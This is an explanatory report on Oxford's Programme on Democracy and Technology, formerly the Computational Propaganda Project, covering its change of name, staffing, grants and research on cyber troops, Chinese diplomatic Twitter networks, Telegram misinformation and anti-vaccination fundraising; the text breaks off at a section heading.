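# The Programme on Democracy and Technology at Oxford: its change of name and its research since 2020

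## What changed when the Computational Propaganda Project became the Programme on Democracy and Technology?

The Programme on Democracy and Technology (DemTech) is a research group at the University of Oxford that studies how political actors use digital technology to influence public life. It belongs to the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a department the university founded in 2001 to study the social effects of digital technology. Its director is Philip Howard, a sociologist who came to Oxford as a professor in 2015. Until early 2021 the group was called the Computational Propaganda Project, or ComProp.

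The new name nominally widened the group's subject from propaganda to democracy and technology in general, but the group's descriptions of its own work have changed much less. The date of the name change has to be pieced together.

### What the old name meant

Computational propaganda is the use of algorithms, automation and large data sets to manipulate public opinion. Howard and Samuel Woolley, then his doctoral student at the University of Washington in Seattle, coined the term for a research grant, Woolley recalled in *Sam Woolley*, a 2018 interview for the American documentary series Frontline. At first they were mainly interested in political bots, programs that run social media accounts and pose as people. Woolley explained that five or ten people could use bots to pass for many thousands, and that one person with 10,000 bots could push a topic into a platform's "trending" list. Anyone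 who took the list as a measure of popularity would then see support that did not exist. Woolley worried less that this changed votes than that it confused people about what had happened in politics.

The definition of computational propaganda loosened over time. *The Global Disinformation Order* (Bradshaw and Howard, 2019), one of the group's surveys of political manipulation around the world, described it as the use of algorithms, automation and big data "to shape public life". That wording no longer mentions manipulation and would fit much ordinary digital campaigning, so the old name already covered more than bots.

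### From Seattle to Oxford

The Programme on Democracy and Technology gives two dates for its beginning. On its "About" page, it traces its work back to 2012, and its project page on the Oxford Internet Institute's website, *Programme on Democracy and Technology*, lists January 2012 as the starting date. But in the group's list of grants, *Funding Partners*, the team begins in January 2016, as ComProp.

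Howard was not at Oxford in 2012. According to the CV in his proposal for European funding (Howard 2015, *Computational Propaganda*), he was at the University of Washington until that year, then at Princeton, and from 2013 at the Central European University in Budapest. The earlier date therefore almost certainly refers to work he began in the United States. An older project page of the Oxford Internet Institute supports this reading. It begins "Since 2012", and the text that follows matches, nearly word for word, the summary of a US National Science Foundation grant to the University of Washington for research on the production and detection of bots. That research ran from 15 September 2014 to 31 August 2016, according to CPS-VO's *EAGER*, an entry in an online archive of research projects.

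It is less clear what happened in 2012. *Computational Propaganda Project*, an undated page on Howard's own website, also says the project began that year and lists collaborators in Seattle and Budapest, but it doesn't link the date to a grant or publication. Woolley, who told Frontline he was project manager from the start, said the project began in 2013, when he arrived in Seattle as a doctoral student. He remembered that Howard had already written a couple of articles by then, which may explain the earlier date. By December 2014 the two were writing about the subject for a general audience. *Bad News Bots* (Woolley and Howard, 2014) named more than a dozen countries where political actors had used bots. It seems fair to treat 2012 as the start of Howard's line of research, and January 2016 as the start of the group at Oxford.

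### The European grant

The European Research Council, which funds academic research for the European Union, gave Howard a five-year grant of just under €2 million, number 648311, to study bots and algorithms in European politics. The grant's official acronym was COMPROP, so the group and its largest grant shared a name. Sources disagree about the grant's dates. *Computational Propaganda* (Howard, 2018), a summary of the award, gives 1 July 2015 to 30 June 2020. *COMPROP* (Opendata, web and dolomites), a page on a private website that republishes EU grant data, gives 1 January 2016 to 31 December 2020. The later dates probably applied, since they fit the founding date in the group's list of grants.

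Howard had three aims, according to *Computational Propaganda*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database. He wanted to make the study of political bots rigorous in both social and computer science, develop a critical theory of how digital manipulation affects political outcomes, and find out how social media propaganda affects the organisation and vitality of social movements.

The researchers planned to begin with fieldwork in several countries, interviewing people who make bots and computer scientists who try to catch them. They would also build a database of incidents in which political actors had used bots, and analyse it with conventional statistics and fuzzy-set methods, which compare cases by the degree to which each belongs to a category. The team hoped to use this work to develop better ways of detecting bots. A separate work package covered sharing the results with the intended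 users, who were technology companies, civil society groups, policymakers and other scholars.

The research had expanded beyond its original plan well before the group changed its name. The team started with Twitter because it could get data there, Woolley told Frontline. It later found computational propaganda on Facebook, Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and the dating app Tinder, according to CORDIS's *The secret robot armies fighting to undermine democracy*, an EU article on the results. The team also shifted its attention from the accounts that spread messages to the messages themselves. It defined "junk news" as misleading, deceptive or incorrect propaganda that its makers present as real news. A separate programme with Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which began in 2017, extended the group's research to misinformation about science, and the pandemic then made health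 a central topic.

### Publishing at speed

Howard had promised the European Research Council "real-time" social science. To deliver this, the group produced short Data Memos around elections and gave selected journalists and policymakers access to them under embargo, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's older project page. In June 2017 the team also held press briefings in London, Washington and Palo Alto on how to cover the manipulation of public opinion on social media.

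A briefing from the last weeks of the grant shows how quickly the project could work. Au, Bright and Howard (2020) dated *Social Media Junk News concerning Pfizer's Vaccine* 14 December 2020, four days after the end of the week it covered. They measured the spread of news on six platforms and found that the average article from a state-backed outlet reached over 7,400 users that week, compared with over 4,400 for a mainstream article and over 2,000 for a junk health article. Mainstream outlets still had by far the largest total distribution.

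This way of working had drawbacks. Social media companies attacked the group's methods for identifying bots, and Woolley conceded to Frontline that the criticism was probably right in some ways, since the team was just starting out and did not yet know the best way to capture data. He also said he had invited the companies to help build a better method, but that nothing came of it. Openness about methods also helped bot makers. Howard told CORDIS that a bot writer in Germany and his team would read the group's papers and then adjust their programs to stay just under the detection threshold.

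### When the name changed

No dated announcement of the new name has been found, so the date has to be worked out from other documents, several of which have been edited since they were first published.

The new name may first have been used in 2020, for a grant from Craig Newmark Philanthropies, an American foundation. The group's list of grants gives the title as "Democracy & Technology Programme". The list is weak evidence, because the Programme on Democracy and Technology has since added its new name to older entries. It even changed "COMPROP objectives" to "DemTech objectives" in the entry for the 2015 European grant. But it kept most of the older titles, and two Ford Foundation grants, from 2017 and 2019, are still listed as "Computational Propaganda Core Support". The Newmark title may well be original, in which case Howard was already using the new phrase with a funder while the group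 still published as ComProp.

The December briefing by Au and colleagues still has the old name in its header. *Industrialized Disinformation*, the survey of 81 countries that Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard (2021) published a month later, also uses the old name in the PDF's recommended citation, author biographies and back page. Bradshaw and colleagues' web page for the survey is dated 13 January 2021, but the citation there names the Programme on Democracy & Technology as publisher. Somebody probably updated the page later and left the PDF unchanged.

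The press release from that day was revised in a similar way. The University of Oxford's *Social media manipulation by political actors an industrial scale problem* now has a link to the group's new web address beside the words "Computational Propaganda project". A copy on the science news site phys.org, *Social media manipulation by political actors an industrial scale problem, report finds* (2021), still has the old address there.

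Two weeks later the old name was still in use. On 27 January, Aliaksandr Herasimenka, a postdoctoral researcher in the group, gave an online talk with Howard, *Understanding anti-vaxx communities on social media* (Herasimenka and Howard, 2021), and the Oxford Internet Institute introduced him in its notice as a member of the Computational Propaganda Project. The earliest dated text known to use the new name for the group is the *COVID-19 Misinformation Newsletter 20 Apr 2021* (Programme on Democracy and Technology, 2021), which also credits the January survey to the renamed programme.

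The name seems to have changed publicly between late January and 20 April 2021. Howard's term as director of the OII ended in March, and only the Newmark title would clearly place the new name before then.

### The reason given, and another possible one

The Programme on Democracy and Technology's one known explanation of the change is in its description of a 2021 Ford Foundation grant. It presents its "recent rebrand" as a move from a project on computational propaganda to "a program addressing multiple issues in democracy and technology". The group planned to continue its work on disinformation and add research on how algorithms, data mining, social media and machine learning perpetuate social inequality or extend state surveillance and censorship. It also wanted to expand beyond English-speaking countries and work with social justice organisations outside North America and Europe.

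The geographical ambition needs explaining, since ComProp had already studied elections in Germany, France and Mexico, among other places. But for 35 of the 81 countries in the January survey, including Brazil, China and India, Bradshaw and colleagues relied on English-language reporting, so new partners abroad could have filled a gap. Applicants write such texts with the funder in mind, so the emphasis on inequality and social justice may reflect Ford's priorities as well as the group's own.

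The timing suggests a more practical motive. If the later set of dates is right, the European grant ended on 31 December 2020, and within four months the group had dropped the name it shared with the grant. A group that continues after the project it was built around has ended has good reason to choose a more general name, especially when it needs new funders. But this is an inference, as neither Howard nor the institute has publicly linked the two events in any known document. If the Newmark title is original, someone had also chosen the new phrase before the grant ended, though Howard would have known the end date for years.

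### The remit before and after

The group kept almost the same description of itself when it changed its name. The Credibility Coalition's *Oxford Computational Propaganda Project* reproduces text from the old website, which describes ComProp as studying the interaction of algorithms, automation and politics, including the use of bots to manipulate public opinion. The Programme on Democracy and Technology's *The Team & Funders*, on a website that the renamed group built for civil society organisations, uses almost the same words and lists the same five disciplines in the same order, from organisational sociology to political science.

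The text on the institute's current project page goes back even further, to the American grant of 2014. The original plan, as CPS-VO records it, was to do fieldwork with consultants and computer experts commissioned to make bots, build a database of incidents involving bots, and make better tools for detecting them. In the version that the Oxford Internet Institute now publishes, the experts run or catch "information operations", the databases cover incidents and accounts, and the tools are for detecting and ending interference with democracy. The revised text broadens the subject from bots to organised manipulation of any kind, but does not mention inequality, surveillance or censorship.

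They are also missing from the four research areas on the same page: Covid-19, elections, technology platforms and their governance, and state-sponsored disinformation. Platform governance comes closest to the wider agenda because it covers how companies design their systems and how governments regulate them, but the Oxford Internet Institute defines even this area by the forces that enable or constrain computational propaganda. The page is undated and may be older than the Ford text. Its paragraph on Covid-19 still uses the term "ComProp researchers", so it seems nobody revised the page thoroughly when the name changed.

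The shorter "About" text of the Programme on Democracy and Technology also keeps computational propaganda as a main subject, alongside algorithms and automation, but adds the broad goals of increasing civic engagement and promoting democratic values. The next steps Howard described also focused on propaganda. He told CORDIS that the team was turning to machine learning, and that he was concerned propagandists would use people's social media feeds and behavioural data to write political messages that each person would respond to.

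## Who has led, staffed and paid for the programme since 2021?

Philip Howard has directed the programme throughout. Until March 2021 he was also director of the Oxford Internet Institute, a post two of his colleagues have since held. Several leading researchers from the ComProp years have left, and the last grant on the programme's public list ended in 2023.

### Two different directorships

Howard became director of the Oxford Internet Institute in March 2018, after eighteen months as its director of research, according to the institute's profile of him. The institute's Steering Board picks each director from the faculty for a term of about three years, which it can extend, and the university's Social Sciences Division must approve the choice.

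In January 2021 the board chose Victoria Nash, then Howard's deputy, to succeed him as director of the Oxford Internet Institute. She was due to start on 23 September, according to the institute's *Announcing the OII's next Director* (2021). On 17 March the institute updated the notice to say that Howard would step down early to spend more time helping governments and civil society tackle disinformation about Covid. Nash took over on 26 March.

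Howard left six months before the announced date, but he had already served three years. According to the original notice, his term was due to end on 23 September, whereas the update describes the months up to September as help he had offered with the handover. His stated reason for leaving is plausible, because he had new work of this kind. In 2021 the Oxford Martin School, which funds research within the university, gave him a grant to study vaccine misinformation and advise the government and the National Health Service on countering it.

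Nash stayed as director for longer than one term, announcing in *Dr Nash’s OII Directorship extended to end 2025* (Nash, 2024) that she would remain until the institute had moved into its new building, the Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities. Scott Hale, who combines computer science and social science, succeeded her in January 2026, as the Oxford Internet Institute (2025) had announced the previous October.

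Howard led the programme before, during and after his time as head of the institute, and he is the lead researcher on every award the programme has listed since 2018. Neither Nash nor Hale appears among its participants.

Hale does work on closely related questions, though. He leads the institute's Equitable Access to Quality Information Lab and researches misinformation and communication across languages. He is also director of research at Meedan, a non-profit that develops digital literacy tools, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Scott A. Hale*. The institute would therefore still have people studying misinformation if Howard's programme closed.

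### Who worked there, and who left

The list of participants on the Oxford Internet Institute's project page is the best guide to the programme's staff. It separates current from former members but rarely gives dates, so the order of staff changes is often uncertain.

Aliaksandr Herasimenka, who gave the January 2021 talk with Howard, was the programme's director of research. He has since become a lecturer in data science and communication at Liverpool, according to the University of Liverpool's page *Aliaksandr Herasimenka*. The date of his move is unclear. The Programme on Democracy and Technology's page *Aliaksandr Herasimenka* still lists him as director of research, so the programme's website is not fully up to date.

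Jonathan Bright, previously on the OII's faculty, became head of AI for public services at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, in 2022. He remains a research associate at the OII. He is the only one of the leading researchers whose move has a clear date.

Aleksi Knuutila, an anthropologist and data scientist, was a postdoctoral researcher in the group. The institute now lists him as a former research associate, with no leaving date or new employer. Samantha Bradshaw, lead author of the survey of 81 countries, has also left, but the institute's list does not include her, even among former members.

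Lisa-Maria Neudert helped lead the group's research on Europe. Civitates, a fund run by a network of European foundations, paid for that work. The project page now lists her as a former research assistant, though the institute's directory of doctoral students still includes her. The newest publication on her page at the Programme on Democracy and Technology dates from April 2022, which only roughly indicates when she stopped working there. She later became chief operating officer of Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence, a company she co-founded, according to the International Panel on the Information Environment's *Lisa-Maria Neudert*. Howard also co-founded the company.

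Two people are known to have managed the programme. One of them, Egerton Neto, had previously worked in Brazil's Ministry of Culture and was manager on 20 June 2023, when the institute interviewed him about misinformation and LGBTI+ people. His job was to deal with governments, civil society, companies and the media so that the group's research on misinformation and hate speech would influence policy, according to the Programme on Democracy and Technology's *Egerton Neto*.

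Neto then joined the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a separate scientific body in Switzerland that Howard co-founded. He advises it on external relations in the Global South, according to the IPIE's *Egerton Neto*. The panel was founded while he was programme manager at Oxford, according to *Egerton Neto*, a profile by Connected by Data, where he is a fellow. He had therefore probably started at Oxford before the panel's public launch in May 2023.

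The other manager is Jess Antonio. The programme's page *Jess Antonio* lists her duties as engagement, funding and operations, but it is undated, and it isn't clear whether she came before or after Neto.

Herasimenka is also a consulting scientist for the IPIE's science and methodology committee, according to Tech Policy Press' *Aliaksandr Herasimenka*. So three of the programme's former staff have taken on work at organisations that Howard helped to found. Their departures may not have ended their collaboration with him, and some of the group's expertise may have moved elsewhere.

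### Who is left

Of the people on the project page who are not marked as former, only Howard has a professorship at the institute. Most of the others are outside advisers or associates, including Bright, two members of an advisory board, and a visiting fellow who works for the president of the European Commission. The group also includes one doctoral student, David Michael Kelly, who studies the international governance of new technologies.

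This list leaves out doctoral students whom the institute links to the programme elsewhere. In its student directory, the Oxford Internet Institute describes Alexandra Pavliuc as a researcher on the programme who studies gender in political communication during conflicts. Kate Joynes-Burgess, another doctoral researcher there, uses online ethnography, participant observation and content analysis to study how misinformation affects vaccine hesitancy in the UK. James Ward IV is a third student on the programme. Another student's directory entry still places him at the Computational Propaganda Project.

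According to the listings, the research team in 2026 consists of Howard and a few doctoral students. Some of the students may have finished, and new staff may be missing from outdated pages.

It is also unclear whether the programme is still formally running. The Oxford Internet Institute gives August 2025 as the project's end date, but the text below that date describes the work in the present tense, as does the programme's *About DemTech*. The institute's profile of Howard also still lists him as the programme's director. Old web pages often keep the present tense long after a project has ended, so the wording is weak evidence that the programme continues. The end date is not decisive either, since somebody may have entered it years earlier as a planned finish, or it may mark the end of an administrative record. Howard most likely still holds the title while the programme does much less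 than it did in 2021, but no announcement of a closure or renewal has been found.

### Howard's other commitments

According to his Oxford Internet Institute profile, Howard is a visiting fellow at the Carr Center for Human Rights at Harvard's Kennedy School. The profile also lists paid work advising UNICEF and unpaid work advising the European Commission and the British and American legislatures, among others.

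Howard also co-founded Pattrn.AI Analytics and Intelligence, a spin-off from the university and evidently the same firm as Neudert's. He describes his work there as strategic advising for public agencies. Neither his profile nor Neudert's lists any clients or products.

The profiles don't show that the company took over work from the programme, and the two could easily exist side by side. But the company's advising resembles work the programme's funders had already paid for. Craig Newmark Philanthropies, for instance, supported regular consultations with public officials about disinformation. If agencies now get this advice from the company, the programme has less reason to provide it.

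Howard is also not currently taking students at the institute, according to the profile. This could mean that the programme is winding down, since doctoral students now seem to make up most of its team, but he could equally be away temporarily or have a full workload. Hale, who has just begun running the whole institute, also warns applicants that he may take very few new students or none.

### The money

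The grants listed by the Programme on Democracy and Technology show a clear peak in 2018. The table groups them by the year they began.

| First year | Funders and amounts | Last year of any award |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Luminate, $1,030,627; Hewlett Foundation, $750,000; Microsoft, $210,000; Adessium Foundation, €620,000 | 2022 |
| 2019 | Ford Foundation, $300,000; Open Society Foundations, $200,000; Civitates, €175,800; Fondation Nicolas Puech, £150,000 | 2021 |
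| 2020 | Craig Newmark Philanthropies, $200,000 | 2021 |
| 2021 | Ford Foundation, $300,000; Oxford Martin School, £99,468 | 2023 |

The awards that began in 2018 total about $1.99 million plus €620,000. Those from 2019 total $500,000, €175,800 and £150,000, and the totals for 2020 and 2021 are smaller still.

Much of this money was for work on elections and for contact with policymakers. The Hewlett Foundation paid for an observatory to track polarisation and junk news in American elections, while Adessium supported similar work in Europe. Civitates wanted the team to follow viral misinformation into encrypted chat apps and to study faked videos and images. Microsoft, the only company on the list, donated money for research on elections around the world and for advice to policymakers. The group studies technology companies, and Microsoft's gift made up about a tenth of the dollar total for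 2018, though philanthropic foundations gave far more.

The Newmark grant was core support, which pays for a group's general work instead of one defined study, but it came with a fairly specific plan. The team was to track influence campaigns from the 2020 American primaries into the first 100 days of the next presidential term, and build up its ability to detect deepfakes. The Ford grant of 2021, also core support, is the only award on the list tied to the wider remit that came with the new name.

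The decline was less steep for the people working there than the grants' start dates suggest, because the large awards from 2018 lasted several years. Ten of the listed awards were still running for at least part of 2021, four for part of 2022, and only the Ford grant continued into 2023. The renamed programme therefore began with plenty of money, most of it raised under the old name, and any shortage came a year or two later. That timing would fit Bright's move in 2022 and the other departures, but the grants may have had little to do with them, since Bright had a faculty post and the other moves have no firm dates.

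The list is good evidence that the programme was announcing fewer and smaller awards by 2021 than in 2018. It is much weaker evidence about the period after 2023, because whoever maintained the page may have stopped adding to it. This is a real possibility, since the entry for Herasimenka on the same website is outdated. Neto's presence in June 2023 shows that the programme still had a manager in the Ford grant's final year, but not who paid him.

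Other sources point to support that the list leaves out. The Oxford Internet Institute says Joynes-Burgess has a scholarship from the Wellcome Trust, a British health research charity. The programme may have had no reason to list it, since such a scholarship belongs to the student. Howard writes in his declaration of interests that public science agencies in the European Union, the UK and the United States have been his main source of support over the past five years, but the European Research Council is the only such agency on the programme's list. The declaration mentions a British government department created in February 2023, so he must have written or revised it after that. Either he had other public grants, perhaps for work outside the programme, or part of the declaration is older than the rest.

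The programme could continue without new grants, because Howard has a permanent chair at Oxford and doctoral students can bring their own scholarships. Postdoctoral researchers and a full-time manager are harder to keep without outside money, and it is unclear whether anyone currently holds those posts.

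## What has the programme found about propaganda and misinformation since the change?

The programme's four main studies since January 2021 cover government propaganda teams, Chinese diplomats on Twitter, misleading news on the messaging app Telegram, and how anti-vaccination websites raise money. None of their data is newer than May 2021, so the findings describe the internet around the time of the name change.

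### Counting cyber troops

From 2017 the group published a yearly inventory of "cyber troops", its term for government or party teams that manipulate opinion on social media. Bradshaw and Howard counted 28 countries with such teams in 2017, 48 in 2018 and 70 in 2019. Bradshaw and colleagues counted 81 in the January 2021 edition.

They reached this number in four steps. They first searched a news database and three search engines for words such as "bot", "troll", "fake account" and "psyops". They scored each article's credibility from one to three, discarded the least credible group (content farms and personal or highly partisan blogs), and coded the rest in a spreadsheet. Research assistants then looked for further evidence in government reports, academic studies and papers by think tanks and civil society groups. Next, they used this material to write a short profile of each country. Bradshaw,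 Campbell-Smith and colleagues (2021) published the profiles separately in *Country Case Studies*. The profiles draw on more than 1,300 sources, or about 16 per country. Finally, outside experts checked the drafts for errors and suggested sources in other languages.

The team found government agencies manipulating opinion in 62 countries, and parties or politicians doing so in 61. It found accounts run by people in 79 countries and automated accounts in 57, so bots, the first subject of Howard's research, were no longer the most widespread tool. In 59 countries, trolls attacked opponents, activists or journalists. Deepfakes were still rare in political deception, and propagandists mostly relied on ordinary editing, as when someone altered a video of Argentina's security minister to make her look drunk. That finding predates the wide availability of generative AI, so it is weak evidence about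 propaganda in 2026.

The sharpest rise was in the use of private companies. Bradshaw and colleagues found firms working for political actors in 48 countries, up from 25 a year earlier and nine in 2017. The group's web page for the survey gives the figure as 48 "instances", but it is a count of countries, and one country can have several contracts. The team also found almost $60 million in spending on such firms since 2009. Elsewhere in the report they seem to date this spending to 2019 and 2020, but the longer period is probably right, since they give it three times. They suspected the true total was much higher, because they counted only confirmed contracts.

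### More manipulation or more reporting?

The rise from 70 countries to 81 is weak evidence that manipulation itself increased. Bradshaw and colleagues could count only manipulation that someone had already made public, and they wrote that there was almost certainly more. The total can therefore rise when a journalist exposes an old operation as well as when a government starts a new one. It is also unlikely to fall, because the team pooled evidence over a long period. Their table of fake accounts, for instance, covers 2010 to 2020.

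More cyber troop activity was clearly being exposed at the time. Between January 2019 and November 2020, Facebook and Twitter announced that they had removed more than 317,000 accounts and pages linked to cyber troops. Bradshaw and colleagues say that such announcements and investigative journalism helped identify more of the private firms. This could explain much of the increase from 25 countries to 48. The team also changed what it counted, adding state-funded media to the category of government agencies.

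More governments and parties may well have taken up manipulation, but to show that, the team would have needed to search the same countries equally hard each year and work out when each operation began.

The University of Oxford's press release made the result sound stronger by saying there was evidence in every one of the 80-plus countries surveyed. The 81 are only the countries where the team found evidence, but the press release's wording suggests that it found evidence in every country it checked. One agency or party was also enough for a country to be included. Bradshaw and colleagues tried to separate large operations from small ones by rating each country's capacity as high, medium or low, but they put Australia in the high group in their text and in the medium group in their table.

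The inventory is more useful as a catalogue of documented cases than as a measure of change. It is good evidence that organised manipulation was common by 2020, in democracies as well as dictatorships. It is unclear whether the group has published another edition since.

### The ambassador's retweets

In May 2021 the group published two reports on Chinese diplomats' use of social media. The reports resulted from a seven-month investigation with the Associated Press, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Chinese actors using social media networks to influence foreign public opinion*.

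In *China's Public Diplomacy Operations*, Schliebs, Bailey and colleagues found 189 Chinese diplomatic accounts worldwide on Twitter, which China blocks at home. Together, the accounts tweeted an average of 778 times a day. About 150,000 users retweeted them between June 2020 and January 2021, but the most active 1% produced nearly half of the retweets. A tenth of the retweets came from accounts that Twitter had suspended by March 2021.

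Neither figure proves that the support was fake. Real enthusiasts also retweet a lot, and Twitter suspends accounts for other reasons, such as hate speech and copyright infringement. The researchers had firmer results on labelling. Only 27 of the 189 accounts carried Twitter's label for government officials. Facebook had labelled only 66% of the English-language pages of Chinese state media, but the share rose to 96% after the team sent the company a list.

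The companion report on Britain provides much better evidence of fakery. For *China’s Inauthentic UK Twitter Diplomacy*, Schliebs, Bailey and colleagues (2021) collected every retweet of and reply to the Chinese ambassador in London, Liu Xiaoming, and his embassy over eight months. They identified 62 accounts that appeared to work together. None used a real name or a genuine profile picture, and many posed as British, with names such as "JenniferatUK". The team compared these accounts with 6,414 other users who had engaged with the diplomats.

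Many honest people use Twitter anonymously, so the researchers could not tell much from any one account. They looked instead for links between accounts, comparing when they were created and when they became active. Eighteen of the 62 were created on five days in April and August 2020, some only minutes apart. Sixteen accounts began amplifying the diplomats on 12 or 13 August, although nine of these had been created between 2016 and 2019.

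The team also counted how often two accounts retweeted or replied to a diplomat within sixty seconds of each other, ignoring pairs that did so only once. Several accounts did it more than eighty times. These matches often came hours or even days after the diplomat had posted, which makes it less likely that strangers were just reacting quickly to a new tweet. In some cases up to five accounts took turns, each sending a burst of retweets before the next one started, and they kept to the same order day after day. The most likely explanation is that one person was switching between accounts.

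For the last test, which compared users' language, Schliebs and colleagues split about 53,000 replies into phrases of four to six words and kept those that at least five users had written. On average, an account in the network shared 49 phrases with the ambassador or embassy, compared with 0.5 for other users. More than half of the 62 accounts had also posted identical responses to a diplomat's tweet, which nobody in the comparison group had done.

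These contrasts are somewhat exaggerated, because the team put an account in the network only if it showed signs of coordination or probably shared an operator with one that did. Accounts chosen partly for copying each other will copy more than the rest. But the case for coordination doesn't depend on any one test, and Twitter's actions support it. The company had suspended 31 of the accounts before March 2021, and within a day of the researchers' report it suspended the 29 that were still active.

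The network supplied 44% of the ambassador's retweets and 20% of the replies to him, or about a third of the two combined. Schliebs and colleagues conclude that it accounted for nearly half of all engagement, but this is true only of retweets.

The accounts probably had little direct influence on the British public. Few had genuine followers, and their replies drew hardly any further response. Their retweets may have made the ambassador look popular or led Twitter's algorithm to show his posts to more people, but the team measured neither effect.

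The researchers also could not say who was behind the accounts, and they did not attribute them to the Chinese state. The US State Department had gone further in May 2020, linking a similar operation to the Chinese Communist Party, but Twitter disputed its evidence. Later in 2021, Schliebs and the American broadcaster NBC found another network. DemTech's *China Information Operations Newsletter 5 November 2021* (2021) reported that about 500 accounts linked to China were spreading the story that Covid-19 had reached Wuhan in lobsters from Maine.

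### Two readings of one Telegram study

Telegram moderates posts very lightly, and many researchers expected misinformation to spread widely there. The group's early results seemed to support this expectation. In *Junk News Distribution on Telegram*, Knuutila, Herasimenka and colleagues (2020) reported that junk news received a third of the views they counted for prominent English-language news sources.

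The later journal article, *Misinformation and professional news on largely unmoderated platforms* (Herasimenka, Bright and colleagues, 2022), gave a milder picture. According to its abstract, users shared links to misleading sources more often than links to professional news, but the misleading links stayed in relatively few channels. In a newsletter, Herasimenka (2022) drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same article, that trusted news "can still dominate political information on Telegram". Both statements have support, but they rest on different measures.

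The data came from an open archive of 317 million messages, whose creators had started with 250 English-language channels and followed reposts to find others. Herasimenka and colleagues took the messages from October 2018 to September 2019 and picked out about 200,000 that linked to websites on either of two lists. One list had 94 misleading sources, and the other had 14 news organisations that Americans trusted at least twice as often as they distrusted.

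| Measure | Professional news | Misleading sources |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a link | 126,515 | 76,056 |
| Channels where the links appeared | 1,258 | 435 |
| Posts per channel | 101 | 175 |
| Views per post, after adjustment | Baseline | 14% fewer |
| Odds of a repost in another channel, after adjustment | Baseline | 4.17 times as high |

The adjustments account for the date of a post and the channel's number of subscribers. The estimate for views also accounts for shares, and vice versa.

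The abstract's claim about sharing depends on the last row. "Sharing" here means reposting a message from one channel in another, which people seldom did. The average post had 0.02 shares, so even with a fourfold difference, most misleading posts were not shared. The newsletter's claim depends on the numbers of posts, channels and views, which are all higher for professional news, but "dominate" is a strong word for 62% of the posts. The remaining 38% is also not far from the one-third of views in the 2020 memo, so the group may have changed what it emphasises more than what it found.

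One passage in the article seems to show the opposite, but it probably contains an error. Herasimenka and colleagues write that the average post with a professional link had about 180 views and the average post with a misleading link had 1,729. In their table, however, 180 is the mean number of views and 1,729 is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The table is almost certainly right, because the figures for shares follow the same pattern.

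Herasimenka and colleagues also conclude that misinformation has a small and active community of users. Their data partly supports this, since channels with misleading links had 18% more views per subscriber than other channels, after allowing for how much they posted. But the researchers observed channels rather than individual people, so they couldn't tell how many users followed several of these channels or believed what they read.

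The article and the newsletter also differ on algorithms. Telegram had no automatically ranked timeline, and in the newsletter Herasimenka took the strength of trusted news there as a sign of how much ranking algorithms matter on other platforms. In the article, he and his colleagues stressed that misleading links could spread virally even without such a timeline. They studied only Telegram, so the study can't show how much difference the algorithms make.

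The newsletter cited the result in a discussion of disinformation about the war in Ukraine, where it is harder to apply. The data ends more than two years before the full-scale invasion and covers links to news sites aimed mainly at Americans. After February 2022, many people followed the war through Telegram channels run by anonymous military bloggers and government bodies, according to Social Media Lab's *Who's Telling the Story of the Russia-Ukraine War on Telegram?*, which announces a newer paper on those channels. A count of links to 108 websites would have missed much of that material.

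### How anti-vaccination sites raise money

The group also studied how anti-vaccination campaigners fund their work. *The political economy of digital profiteering*, by Herasimenka, Au and colleagues, reported the results in the *Journal of Communication* in December 2022. The Oxford Martin School and others supported the research.

The team started from a list of known misinformation sites, added others from earlier research and watchdog reports, and followed links to find more. Coders rated each site twice on a three-point scale, and the team kept only those that published almost exclusively against vaccination. This rule excluded large misinformation sites that attack vaccines only occasionally, and left 59 groups, all with websites in English.

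Five researchers, working in pairs, then checked each site for five sources of income. They recorded only whether a source was present, not how much it brought in. They agreed well on whether a site asked for donations, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The score was only about 0.6 for advertising and both kinds of sales, so those figures are less certain, though the team considered that score acceptable for an exploratory study.

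Donations were the most common source of income: 34 of the 59 sites asked for them, and 26 of those took payments through PayPal. Twenty-four sites sold books, films or other information, and 18 sold merchandise or products such as food supplements. Thirteen carried advertising and ten charged membership fees. One site, Stop Mandatory Vaccination, sold advertising packages for $59 to $239 and offered a supplement for children who had supposedly fallen ill after vaccination.

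The team also looked for hidden connections between sites. Website owners who use Google's advertising or visitor-tracking services put an identification number in their pages, and the same number on two sites suggests a common owner. The researchers used these numbers to link one anti-vaccination site to a group of 20 web domains, several of which sold health products. Sites with different owners can share a number if a web designer reuses code for different clients, but the anti-vaccination site also advertised one of the shops.

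Herasimenka and colleagues report that 85% of the sites showed some evidence of raising money. A note to their table gives 51 out of 59, or 86%, which includes sites whose only sign of fundraising was a link to other websites. Herasimenka (2023) described this as an "attempt to make profit" in the institute's press release, *New research uncovers how misinformation groups make money online*. The study doesn't show that the groups were seeking a profit, since a group may ask for donations just to keep its website running, and the researchers had income figures in only a few cases. One group, Physicians for Informed Consent, reported income of $165,188 for 2019, of which $46,100 came from membership fees and the rest from donations and grants.

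The results suggest that most of these groups would still have other ways to raise money if advertising were cut off. Herasimenka and colleagues therefore wanted payment companies, online shops and crowdfunding sites to refuse these groups as well. They admitted that it was hard to know how much this would help, and their data can't show whether a group with less money would publish less.

### The newsletters

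The programme also sent out newsletters on information operations, mostly digests of other people's work. DemTech and PeaceTech Lab, an American non-profit, jointly produced the *War in Ukraine and Disinformation Newsletter* (2022), which began in March 2022 and was still appearing that August. Two of the programme's researchers, Hannah Bailey and Hannah Kirk, edited an older newsletter on China, according to DemTech's *China Information Operations Newsletters* (2021).

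The issue that featured the Telegram article was fairly typical in its mix. Herasimenka also summarised a study of more than 230,000 messages from 27 Polish-language Telegram channels hostile to Ukrainian refugees, and a Stanford paper that found that 39.6% of comments in a Reddit forum on Russia matched the narratives of pro-war websites. The newsletter occasionally included the programme's own research. *War in Ukraine and Disinformation Newsletter 17 March 2022* (Herasimenka and Recanati, 2022) included a *Washington Post* story, based partly on Howard's research, about Russian state media spreading false claims of Ukrainian nuclear ambitions just before the invasion.

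## How far has the work moved beyond propaganda?

In 2021 the programme promised the Ford Foundation new research on inequality, surveillance and censorship, and partners outside North America and Europe. The clearest examples of such work came from a sister project, the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance (OxCAIGG), which published its final report that December. Howard has since helped build the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), which mostly reviews other people's research but covers a wider range of subjects.

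### A commission on government AI

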